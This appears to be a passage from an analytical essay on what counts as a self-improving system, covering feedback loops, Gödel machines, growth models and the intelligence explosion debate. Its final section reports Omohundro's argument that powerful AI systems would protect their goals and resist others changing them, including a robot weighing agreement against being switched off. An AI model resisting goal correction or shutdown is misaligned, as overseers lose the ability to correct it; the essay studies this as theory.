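xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, eₜ; sₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, xₜ, eₜ)

Over a short period s hardly changes, so the system seems to follow the rule f with s fixed, but over a longer period s changes and the system seems to follow a new rule. In the thermostat, x is whether the heating is on and s is the lead. In a neural network, x is the activity a photograph produces and s is the weights. In a government department, x might be today's decisions and s the procedures for making them.

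People who say a system has changed how it works usually mean that s has changed. Ashby's argument shows only that the pair f and g stays the same. One could add slower variables that alter how g works, as in the third controller, whose rate of improvement also rises. Even then, a fixed rule would still govern all the variables together.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A fixed rule need not severely limit a system, even though it settles in advance how everything else will change. A computer's processor, for example, follows a fixed rule: it reads an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves to the next one. Because the instructions are stored in memory, a program can overwrite them. Suppose a program adds 1 to a counter on every pass, and after the third pass it replaces the instruction "add 1" with "add 2". The counter goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 7. The program has changed, but the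 processor has followed the same rule throughout. The same processor can also run a chess program or a payroll system, within the limits of its memory and speed.

Berrisford is not convinced that such a machine organises itself, and asks what triggers the change, how the machine chooses between possible changes, and whether someone prescribed the options. Berrisford prefers to say that a higher system changes a lower one. Two tennis players who want to change the rules of their match have to stop playing and agree on the new rules. While they are doing this, they belong to a rule-making system and not to the match. Similarly, fishermen who share a fishing ground stop fishing to set limits on the catch.

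This is a reasonable description of the fishermen, but the group can still improve itself. The meeting is outside the system if the system is only the fleet working under its current rules, but if the system is the group of fishermen, including their meetings, then the group has changed its own rules. The goal might be a good catch every year, and the new limits might make the group better able to achieve it.

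Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, asks whether a program that rewrites itself must leave some of its code unchanged, such as the part that checks changes. By Ashby's argument, something always stays the same, but that could be the processor's rule rather than any of the program's code.

The argument therefore does not refute the three clauses of the definition. They require a rise in A(m), the ability of a system in condition m, and m is only part of the state on which the fixed rule F acts. "Self-improving" describes part of a whole that follows one rule, and the remaining difficulty is to say which part.

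### Drawing the boundary

Whether a change counts as self-improvement depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. When a technician sets the thermostat's lead by hand, the thermostat has not improved itself, but the thermostat and technician together have. If the system is only the memory cell that holds the lead, even the self-adjusting thermostat's changes to the lead come from outside the system.

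The boundary of a self-improving system has to leave out the tasks, because measuring ability requires putting the system into a range of environments, and a system that includes its whole environment leaves nothing to vary. We therefore can't avoid choosing a boundary by including everything that affects the result. For self-organisation, by contrast, the environment has been included. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *SELF-ORGANIZING SYSTEM*, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster argued that an organism organises itself only together with its environment, and Ashby came to define self-organising systems in the same way.

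The system's boundary must also stay in the same place for both measurements. If a company with 10 engineers hires 90 more and we test the 10 before and the 100 after, we have compared two different systems. We could instead treat the company as one system that can grow, but then hiring is one of its activities and the first measurement must cover the whole company too.

Yampolskiy raises a related problem: a program could rewrite itself so often that hardly any original code remained, and it would then be unclear what "self" refers to. Yampolskiy suggests avoiding the question by saying that the program creates a different system that is better at the same goals. But we still call an animal the same animal after it has replaced much of its matter. The boundary of a self can follow a role or a line of descent instead of particular parts. A line of programs has therefore improved if a new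 program takes over the old one's task and memory. If the old program keeps running unchanged beside the new one, it has built something better without improving itself.

### Memory, lessons and retraining

Yampolskiy notes that almost any system performs better with more memory, a faster processor or better sensors. Yampolskiy does not count this as recursive self-improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to design a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the existing kind.

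Buying memory can count as self-improvement in the general sense. Suppose a program earns money by translating documents and spends it on memory, which lets it translate longer ones accurately. The program's own activity caused the change, so it meets the third clause. Whether it meets the second depends on which resources the comparison holds constant. Its ability has risen if only time and electricity are held constant and the memory belongs to the system, but not if memory is held constant too. If an engineer adds the memory without being asked, the program fails the third clause regardless of which resources are held constant.

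A student with a teacher is a clearer case of self-improvement, even though much of the information comes from outside. The teacher explains how to solve an equation, but the student has to work through it and remember the method. Outside help is compatible with the third clause as long as what the system does with it produces the rise.

Whether a language model improves itself when a company retrains it depends on what the model does. If engineers collect its mistakes, write better answers and train it on them, the model isn't improving itself, because it only supplies information that the engineers use to choose the training. If the model writes new problems, solves them, rejects its bad solutions and starts a training program on the rest, it does most of what the engineers did. The model and training program together are then self-improving, even if the training program never changes.

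### Improvement through research

In most AI development today, people and AI systems work together on the next generation of AI. Yampolskiy calls this indirect recursive improvement, and uses "direct" only for a system that makes all its modifications itself. In Yampolskiy's view, indirect improvement is not really self-improvement as long as the human scientists stay the same.

This last condition is too strict, because a group can improve even if some of its members do not, just as the homeostat improved but kept the same magnets. A laboratory that makes better tools and uses them to do better research has increased its ability through its own activity.

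Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that research and development is the most direct route to rapid improvement in AI. AI systems can automate AI research tasks, which speeds up the production of better systems that can automate more of those tasks. None of these systems has to rewrite itself. Drexler contrasts this distributed process, in which agents are one kind of product among many, with the more familiar picture of a single opaque agent that drives progress by improving itself internally. Agents that modify themselves may become easier to build, but there will be less reason to build them, because the research process will already provide the same abilities.

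Drexler's account extends the boundary from a program to a whole research process, which makes the first clause harder to meet. A single laboratory may have a goal, such as building a better translator, and will try another method if one fails. But an entire industry contains competing firms with different aims, so it may have no single goal against which to measure its ability. Drexler expects human goals to guide AI services, but that does not give the whole network a single goal.

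### Who judges the changes

A system that could alter its own test might raise its score without getting any better. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) describes MetaRSI-v1, which addresses this problem by sealing off the evaluator from the three components that make changes. One component produces training data, another edits the scaffold around a language model, and the third trains the model's weights. Each can write only to its own area.

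Higher levels of the system choose the order in which the components work, revise how each component proposes changes, and later revise the method for choosing that order. Ashby's argument implies that something must stay fixed, and Tan and colleagues chose to fix the test. Similarly, the homeostat's magnets cannot alter the 45-degree limit that triggers the switches.

A system evaluated by an outside judge can still improve itself, just as a student graded by an examiner still does their own learning. But a judge that chooses which changes to keep contributes information to the improvement. Picking the best of 1,024 randomly proposed versions supplies up to 10 bits, while picking between two versions that are both good supplies at most 1 bit.

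Many systems judge changes by a test that people wrote. Of 45 recent systems that Tan and colleagues surveyed, 69% relied on a target that a machine could check automatically, such as a set of software tests or an answer key. In a wider count, 53 of 55 improvement loops were in fields where a program, a simulation or a repeat of an earlier result can show whether a change worked, and the other two were in robotics and law. Where no such check exists, people usually have to judge each change, so more of the improvement depends on them.

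Tan and colleagues also try to make clear where their system's gains come from. In their experiments, the model being improved fills every role that needs a model, so the gains cannot come from a stronger model's hidden help. But they define the controlling roles by what each may read and write, and a human expert could fill any of them. The same design could therefore describe a self-improving program or a team in which people make the main decisions.

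Liu and colleagues, in their roadmap of November 2026, separate two questions that the word "self" tends to combine: what changes, and who or what drives the change. They distinguish four kinds of feedback that can drive it:

- guidance from people;
- direct results from the environment, such as whether a program runs;
- judgements by AI systems;
- feedback whose own methods change with experience.

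Any of these can guide a change to any part of a system. A model might edit its own memory because a person complained, or an engineer might edit that memory because another model found a fault.

Liu and colleagues place the model and its scaffold inside the system and the environment outside it, but they also list the environment among the things that can improve, for example when a system creates better practice tasks for itself. Under the growth clause, better practice tasks are not themselves an improvement, but they can cause one if the system then does better on the original range of tasks.

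### A test by removal

To find out how much a system contributed to its own improvement, one can repeat the process without its contribution and see how much of the gain remains. Let G be the rise in ability in the normal process and G₀ the rise without the system's contribution. The contribution is then

1 − G₀/G

The self-adjusting thermostat scores 1, because the overshoot stays at 2 degrees if someone disables the adjustment. If a technician sets the lead instead, the thermostat scores 0, because disabling its adjustment makes no difference.

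Most cases lie in between. Suppose a student scores 40 on a maths test, takes a one-term course, and then scores 80 on a similar test. Comparable students who attend the lessons but do no work score 45, and those who work without a teacher score 60.

| | Final score | Gain | Contribution of the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons and work | 80 | 40 | |
| Lessons only | 45 | 5 | 87.5% (the student's work) |
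| Work only | 60 | 20 | 50% (the lessons) |

The contributions add up to more than 100% because the lessons and the work each make the other more effective. They are therefore not shares of a total, and one cannot infer that the teacher contributed only 12.5%.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing part. If a model writes its own training problems, researchers could remove them or replace them with problems written by people. Removing them shows whether they helped at all, and replacing them shows whether they helped more than the human-written problems.

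Disabling a system's self-adjustment can fail to reveal its contribution if a backup takes over. Suppose a technician is waiting to set the lead if the self-adjusting thermostat fails to do so. Disabling the adjustment then leaves the improvement intact, even though the thermostat produced all of it in the normal run. To avoid this, everyone else's actions should be the same in both runs.

The test should remove the system's own part in proposing, choosing and making changes, while keeping the system itself. Recovery requires a patient, but that doesn't mean that patients cure themselves. Measurements that others take of the system should stay in place for the same reason.

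Removal can also measure the designer's contribution. Ashby estimated that to make an ordinary linear system of a thousand variables stable, a designer has to adjust at least a thousand parameters correctly. An ultrastable system of the same size needs only about six items in its specification, because it finds the rest of its settings by itself. The designer still matters, since there would be no search without those six items.

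### The dispute over "self" in 2026

These questions entered public debate in late 2026. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published on 17 November, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. The AI company Anthropic had said in May that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

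Salvaggio doubts that such systems can improve by themselves. A closed loop with nothing to redirect it is like a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which produces an ever harsher noise. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend towards the same ideas. Something has to supply a signal about what is better, and something has to change that signal when it stops being useful.

This is a good objection to a loop that receives no information from outside. It is weaker against an AI system that runs experiments, because the results come from the environment and can contradict the system's predictions, though the system may not use them well.

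The figure for code does not settle the matter either. If Anthropic's engineers could have written the same code themselves in a little more time, most of the improvement would have happened without Claude. An estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is closer to a test by removal. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty. If the earlier pace was 1 unit a year, the new pace was 2, and without AI assistance it would have been 1.2, or 60% of the year's gain.

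Whether the laboratory as a whole can improve itself does not depend on this estimate, because a laboratory can improve its own methods without AI. Anthropic could therefore have been self-improving before Claude wrote any code. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. If removal is the test, there may be no sharp line, only a change in how much of the gain depends on AI rather than people.

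Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked alone on research questions from unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up the engineering, but they did not change direction when an approach had clearly failed, so in that experiment the judgement about when to start again still depended on people.

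## When a system also gets better at improving itself

The second of the three controllers compared earlier only gets better at its task, while the third also gets better at improving itself. Yampolskiy's classification of self-improving software is based on this difference.

### Three levels of change

Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels:

- **Self-modification** changes a program's code without making its algorithm any better. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves so that detection software won't recognise them.
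- **Self-improvement** makes a program better at its task. A program might tune its own settings with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants, keeps and mixes the best ones, and repeats.
- **Recursive self-improvement** also makes each version better than the last at producing the next. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

The general definition requires only the second level, because none of its three clauses concerns the ability to make further improvements. If the virus's goal is to spread, a new disguise helps it get past a scanner that recognises the old one. But each disguise works only as well as the last one did when it was new, so, as with the razor blades, the virus doesn't get better at its goal over several changes.

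Running a program on itself is not enough to reach the third level. Yampolskiy's example is a compiler that makes other programs run faster. If someone applies it to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second. After a few more rounds it would stop changing, because the faster compiler makes the same kinds of optimisation as before, only more quickly.

Yampolskiy also expects the improvements in a truly recursive system to grow over time instead of diminishing. This is better treated as a separate question, because the third controller gets better at improving even though it saves fewer steps each time.

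Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, place virtually all current language-model agents at the second level.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formula can refer to itself. The machine starts with four things:

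- a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life;
- axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting program, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment;
- a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program;
- a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites.

It then works as follows.

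1. While the problem solver deals with the environment, the searcher runs many small programs that propose rewrites and build proofs about them. They can add a line to a proof only by using an axiom, a rule of inference or a direct reading of the machine's own memory.
2. The searcher looks for a proof of one kind of theorem: that switching to the proposed rewrite at a certain time gives a higher expected utility than continuing to run the present program.
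3. If it finds such a proof in time, it hands control to the rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the searcher or both.

The present program would go on searching, so the theorem in step 2 compares the rewrite with everything the machine might find later. Suppose the machine would earn 100 points if it never changed. Rewrite A would earn 110 but delete the searcher. If the machine keeps looking, it can expect to find rewrite B and earn 120, even allowing for the extra search. The machine cannot prove the theorem for A, although A is better than never changing. Schmidhuber therefore calls the rewrites for which the machine can prove the theorem "globally optimal", though they are optimal only relative to the utility function, axioms and searcher the machine started with.

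This also deals with a problem that Yampolskiy attributes to Hugo de Garis: when a system changes its own top level, there is no higher level to judge the change. The Gödel machine doesn't need a higher level, because the expected utility of changing the searcher already includes the effect on all later rewrites, so a single proof covers every level.

The proof requirement makes the machine impractical, partly because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine cannot adopt some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. But people often adopt a change without proof because it did well in tests.

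The search can also take far too long. The first searcher gives each proof-building program a share of time that depends on its length. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. If that program needs 20 steps to produce its proof, a computer that performs a billion steps a second could take more than 60,000 years to find the proof. The machine might speed up its searcher, but only after it has found a proof that the change is worthwhile.

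Some changes are easy to prove worthwhile. Schmidhuber points out that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is clearly worth the short time it takes, whatever the exact utilities. It is much harder to prove that a new training method will help a network recognise birds, because the axioms would have to describe the photographs the network will be given. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that proofs are difficult to obtain for learning systems evaluated through noisy observations.

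Wu and colleagues instead accept a rewrite when it passes a statistical test. If every test had a 5% error rate, a system that ran enough of them would eventually accept a bad rewrite, so they divide a fixed total error rate among all the tests. For example, the first test could have an error rate of 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on, halving each time. The chance of ever accepting a rewrite that is no improvement then stays below 5%, provided that each test is valid. However, later tests need more evidence and miss more of the real improvements.

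*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) also replaces proof with experiments, testing coding agents that edit their own code. The agents cannot change the procedure that chooses which of them to modify and which to keep, so only part of the improvement process can improve.

### Wang's model

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, asks how fast a line of programs could improve if each wrote the next. The model has a finite set of programs, one of which is the best. Each program generates others at random, with its own fixed probabilities. At every step, the current program generates a candidate, which replaces it if the candidate's score is better.

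A program's score is the average number of steps this process would take to get from it to the best program, so lower is better. The process itself depends on the scores, so Wang avoids a circular definition by giving the best program a score of 0 and then adding the others in order, nearest first.

In Wang's example there are four programs, and p₁ is the best:

| Program | What it generates | Score |
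|---|---|---|
| p₁ | itself 97% of the time, each of the others 1% | 0 |
| p₂ | p₁ 75% of the time, p₃ 25% | 1.33 |
| p₃ | each of the four 25% of the time | 2.67 |
| p₄ | p₂ 58% of the time, itself 42% | 3.06 |

If p₃ could only generate p₁ directly, it would need four attempts on average. The average is 2.67 steps only because p₃ sometimes generates p₂ first. p₂ then takes over the search, and it is three times as likely as p₃ to generate p₁.

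Wang then simulated random sets of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2²⁰ (about a million) programs. The first program generated all the others with equal probability, and each of the rest could generate between 10 and 100 programs. The expected number of steps to the best program grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling added about the same number of steps. All 100 runs with the largest set reached the best program. The first program on its own would have needed about a million attempts on average.

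This result depends on knowing the scores in advance, and Wang acknowledges that calculating them takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. The model therefore shows that recursive improvement can be very fast when there is a reliable way to tell which program is better at improving, but not how to find one. The random links also make fast improvement easier, since in a real set of programs, poor programmers might generate only other poor programmers.

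### Sunehag's criterion

Sunehag's measure of ability, grasp, counts the work a system needs to reach each level of performance. In October 2026 Sunehag applied it to the task of producing a better system. A round of improvement shows "positive recursive gain" if it meets two conditions:

1. The system helps to produce its successor. Changing some part of the system would change how the successor comes about.
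2. The successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than the system itself would need, or a larger one with the same work and information.

Recursive self-improvement requires this to continue along a chain of successors, with the same evaluator, system boundary and way of counting work throughout.

The second condition measures each improvement relative to the system that makes it. Suppose a chess engine rated 2,000 produces one rated 2,100. The new engine is better at improving itself if it can gain its next 100 points with less work than the old engine would need to gain 100. Comparing the work each would need to reach 2,200 would probably favor the new engine, but only because it starts closer.

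Very simple programs can pass this test for a while. Sunehag describes a program that looks up binary words in an unsorted catalogue. To find a word, it splits the entries by their first digit, then by the next, and keeps all the groups. Later searches start from these groups. Over a chosen series of requests, each round makes two more words quick to find and takes less work than the round before. If someone undoes the first split made in a round, the next round takes as much work as that one did, so the saving comes from the program's own earlier splits.

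Such a chain can also only last so long, because work comes in whole steps. If an improvement of a given size first takes 1,000 steps, that number can fall at most 999 times. To continue the chain beyond that, the system has to move on to larger improvements or change the information it receives.

Whether a system shows recursive gain can depend on how we measure gains. The third controller shows it if we measure the fraction by which it moves k, which doubles each time for the same work, but not if we measure the steps saved per run.

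The work an improvement requires also differs from the time it takes, so progress can speed up even when each improvement requires more total work. Suppose an improvement requires 1,000 hours of human work and one day of computing, and a laboratory can supply 100 hours of human work a day. If the human work and computing can overlap completely, the improvement takes ten days. AI assistants then cut the human work for the next improvement to 200 hours but raise the computing to five days. That improvement takes five days, although the computers do five times as much work. Sunehag expects progress to speed up in the same way when more people and machines work in parallel or share their results.

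### Recursion and the speed of growth

A simple equation shows how many different speeds recursion allows. Let x be a system's ability and suppose that it grows at the rate

dx/dt = xᵖ, starting from x = 1

The exponent p describes how the rate of improvement depends on ability. If p is 0, the system improves at a constant rate, so it gets no better at improving itself. If p is above 0, each gain makes the next one come faster. If p is below 0, the system keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

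Dividing both sides by xᵖ and integrating gives, for any p except 1,

x¹⁻ᵖ = 1 + (1 − p)t

When p is below 1, the right-hand side grows steadily and x grows as a power of t. When p is above 1, the right-hand side falls to 0 at t = 1/(p − 1). The left-hand side in this case is 1 divided by a positive power of x, so x becomes infinite at that time. When p is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential eᵗ.

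| p | Solution | x at t = 0.9 | x at t = 0.99 | x at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1.9 | 1.99 | 11 |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 2.1 | 2.2 | 36 |
| 1 | eᵗ | 2.5 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 10 | 100 | none |

The last three rows all describe recursive improvement, but only p = 2 leads to a runaway. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proves a more general result. If ability x grows at a rate of at least axᵖ, with p above 1 and a positive constant a, it becomes infinite no later than time x₀¹⁻ᵖ/(a(p − 1)), where x₀ is its starting value. If the rate is at most axᵖ, with p at most 1 and a bounded coefficient a, ability stays finite at every finite time. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a system with p above 1 must eventually stop following the equation. Jafari and colleagues derive ceilings on this growth from limits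 on energy, memory and bandwidth.

Economists use the same threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls acceleration self-sustaining if a technology's percentage growth rate rises with its level when outside inputs such as labour are held fixed. Here the percentage growth rate is proportional to xᵖ⁻¹, which rises with x only if p is above 1. At p = ½, the system's absolute gain increases each year, but its percentage gain falls.

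Whether growth looks exponential also depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a program whose odds of beating a given opponent double every month gains about 120 rating points a month. The same improvement is exponential when plotted as odds and linear when plotted as ratings.

### When improvements multiply

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the exponent into two opposing effects. A more capable AI system makes further research more productive, but progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easier ideas. Burtsev's x is the logarithm of how far the cost of a fixed set of research tasks has fallen. Ignoring delays, it grows at the speed

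v = r · f(x) · e^Φ(x)

Here r is the basic pace of research, f(x) shrinks as progress gets harder, and Φ(x) is the help that AI gives to research. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to x gives

d(ln v)/dx = g − σ

where g is the recursive gain, the rate at which Φ rises, and σ is the hardness, the proportional rate at which f falls. Speed increases with x if g is greater than σ, or in other words if

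R = g/σ

is greater than 1. Burtsev calls R the recursive reproduction number. As with the number of people that each patient infects in an epidemic, a small improvement leads to larger ones if R is above 1 and fades out if R is below 1.

Suppose that g is 3 and that σ is 2/(1 − x), so progress gets harder without limit as x approaches 1. Then

R = 3(1 − x)/2

R is 1.5 at x = 0, falls to 1 at x = ⅓, and is 0.75 at x = ½. The speed in this example is r(1 − x)²e³ˣ, which rises by about 21% between x = 0 and x = ⅓ and then declines. R can therefore be well above 1 without the system accelerating dramatically.

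The example assumes that all the potential gain reaches the next system. Burtsev multiplies the gain by the fraction that survives testing, integration and deployment. In the scenarios, this fraction starts at a half and rises towards 1. With a potential gain of 3, R then starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 near x = 0.2, and drops below 1 again at about x = 0.3.

Fast progress is not evidence that R is above 1, because R does not depend on the basic pace, r. A laboratory that doubles r by hiring people and buying computers doubles its speed at every x and leaves R unchanged. Even when r is fixed, speed is a poor guide to R. In the simple example, progress is about 12% faster at x = ½ than at x = 0, although R has halved. In Burtsev's scenario with the weakest feedback, x reaches 0.8 in 74 years instead of 96, although R never reaches 1.

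A system can also pass R = 1 without anyone noticing, because the amplification starts from almost nothing. Delays slow the amplification further. If improvements take half a year to become better research tools and R is 1.5, a small lead takes at least about ten months to double, however fast the research is.

Several laboratories can have a combined R above 1 even when each laboratory's own R is below 1. Suppose that every improvement in laboratory A leads to 0.6 of an improvement in A's next cycle and 0.6 in B's, and the same holds for B. Alone, A's improvements would shrink from 1 to 0.6 to 0.36. With B, the total across both laboratories grows from 1 to 1.2 to 1.44. For larger networks, Burtsev puts the transfers into a matrix and calculates its spectral radius, the factor by which improvements multiply per cycle in the long run. In one illustrative scenario, three laboratories that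 each have an R below 1 share their advances freely, and the first to get from x = 0.5 to x = 0.8 takes 2.8 years. In another scenario, where the laboratories share little, the first takes 6.1 years, even though the laboratories put in more effort.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's 1965 deduction ends with a machine that can design better machines than people can. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the reasoning from such a machine to an intelligence explosion. If people designed the first such machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each later machine.

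If each machine uses its ability to build a more intelligent one, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers concludes that, unless there are "defeaters", there will eventually be machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Examples of defeaters are a disaster, a lack of motivation or a decision to prevent the process.

The argument does not specify how much better each machine is than the last. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, even though every machine designs a better one. Chalmers therefore needs what Yampolskiy and Wang call the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design the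 next generation. This is an assumption about p or R, and Good's reasoning does not establish it.

Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and then think faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits rule out infinitely many doublings, but Chalmers thinks human thought is probably nowhere near those limits.

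Some critics argue that no system can make itself more intelligent, and Yampolskiy sketches one such argument. If a program could change itself so as to solve a problem, the change could count as part of its solution, so the program could already solve the problem. The argument works only if time is unlimited. Given one second, a chess engine that has built an endgame table can find a move that it could not have found in that time before.

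Another argument, which Yampolskiy attributes to Matt Mahoney, is about information. If a program writes its successors without any outside input, the first version and the number 1,000 are enough to specify the thousandth version. The number adds only about 10 bits, so the thousandth version contains hardly any new information. The endgame table also contains hardly any new information, since a short program can generate it from the rules of chess, but it is useful because of the computation that went into it. The argument therefore limits what a closed system can learn about the world much more than how well it can use what it already has.

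### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants that machines may approach human intelligence but disputes the assumptions about growth. Defenders of an intelligence explosion usually have in mind an increase of several orders of magnitude. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that claims this strong need equally strong evidence.

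Rapid growth often ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Thorstad cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easy ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because a huge increase in labour and capital made up for an 18-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research.

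The main reply is that falling productivity does not prevent an explosion if the amount of research grows fast enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* reports a version of it from Erdil and Besiroglu, who argue that returns can still increase overall if ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. Suppose that technology A grows at the rate

dA/dt = L^0.75 · A^0.5

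where L is the number of researchers. With L fixed, p is 0.5 and the percentage growth rate falls, as Thorstad expects. Now suppose the researchers are AI systems, and the number that a given stock of computers can run rises in proportion to A. Then p is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, and A becomes infinite in finite time, although ideas are as hard to find as before. If L rises only with the square root of A, perhaps because experiments also need scarce equipment, p is 0.875 and there is no explosion.

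Thorstad treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons to doubt an explosion, which together put the burden of proof on those who predict one. The reply is a good answer to the stronger claim that diminishing returns rule out an explosion, but Thorstad doesn't make that claim. Advocates need to show that p would stay high while intelligence grew a thousandfold, and the reply shows only that this is possible.

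According to *Summary*, an online account of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom inferred from past progress in hardware and software that systems become easier to improve in proportion to their power. If the system also supplies most of the effort, its rate of improvement grows with the square of its power, which is the case p = 2. Thorstad replies that the last fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, so improvement has been getting harder.

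In Burtsev's terms, Thorstad's figures for drugs and chips are evidence about hardness, σ. Because people did that research, the figures are weak evidence about the gain, g, when AI systems do the research. Burtsev reports that existing data do not separate σ from g, and chose the values in the scenarios to illustrate different kinds of growth. To estimate R, researchers would have to measure over several development cycles how much each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next.

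## Whether the goals stay the same while the system changes

The growth clause compares a system's ability at two moments, using the same goal both times. But a system that can change how it works may also change its goal, and then someone has to decide which goal to score it on. If it were always scored on its current goal, the quickest way to improve would be to adopt an easier one. For example, a chess program that wins 40% of its games could get a perfect score by changing its goal from winning games to finishing them.

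### Three standards

Imagine a program that starts with the goal of winning at chess, rewrites itself several times, and ends up with the goal of winning at checkers. Its win rates against the same opponents change as follows:

| | Chess | Checkers | Go | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| After | 30% | 60% | 30% | 40% |

The program has become worse when judged by its original goal. It has become better when judged by its current goal, since it now wins 60% of its checkers games, up from 30%. It has stayed the same when judged by a family of goals that gives the three games equal weight.

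Scoring both versions on the current goal does not reward a switch to an easier one. If the program's new goal is only to finish its games, the old version also scores 100%, so there is no improvement. The score rises from 40% to 100% only if each version is scored on the goal it had at the time. However, scoring both versions on the current goal still rewards a system for adopting whatever goal it happens to serve well, so the faulty thermostat's drift to 12 degrees would count as an improvement.

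A family of goals is a suitable standard for a system that other people will direct, such as a robot for hire. To apply it, an observer has to give the system each goal in turn, which is easy with a program that follows instructions but hard with an animal. The original goal is the best default for the growth clause, because an observer can write it down before seeing any results.

### Why a system might protect its goals

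The choice of standard would matter less if self-improving systems kept their goals anyway. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that sufficiently powerful ones would try to. The argument has three premises:

1. The system can foresee how a change to itself would affect what it does later.
2. It judges possible changes by its present goals.
3. A later version with different goals would serve the present goals worse.

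If all three hold, the system has a reason to avoid changing its goals and to stop others from changing them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to want to burn them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against its current goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that a chess robot would resist being made to value checkers as well as chess, because it would then play less chess.

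The argument covers only final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. For example, a chess program that stops trying to capture pawns early because this loses games still has the final goal of winning.

The first premise fails for many self-improving systems. The self-adjusting thermostat and Ashby's homeostat have no model of themselves, so they cannot foresee the effects of any change. Even a system that can model itself may not know exactly what its goals are if its designers left them implicit in a complicated program. Omohundro therefore expects powerful systems to work out their goals explicitly before they modify anything.

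The second premise depends on how the designers define success. Suppose a chess robot counts its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to maximize that number, it can increase the number without playing, but doing so would not help if its goal is to win actual games.

The third premise is usually true, but it has exceptions:

- **Pressure from others.** Suppose a robot expects to play 1,000 more games of chess, or 500 if it agrees to value checkers equally. If it thinks that refusing would lead its owner to switch it off with a probability above 50%, agreeing means more chess. Omohundro gives the similar example of a poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products.
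- **Commitments.** An agent may deter attackers by adopting, and showing them, a goal of retaliating even at a cost to itself. Bostrom notes that an agent could also make itself a more trustworthy partner by adopting the final goal of keeping its promises.
- **Storage.** Part of a goal may cost more to store than it is worth. If a rule has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering and would then be worth 1,000 games, its expected value is a thousandth of a game. The robot should delete the rule if the freed memory would win it even one more game.
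- **Goals about goals.** A person may want to become someone who is moved by compassion. Changing their other goals would then serve a goal they already have.

These exceptions do not refute the argument, because in each case the agent still judges the change by its present goals. It will sometimes give up part of a goal to achieve more of what it wants now.

### Three ways to value the future

Hibbard proved one version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). If an agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases the value it expects, it will not choose to change its utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that this result depends on how the agent calculates that value.

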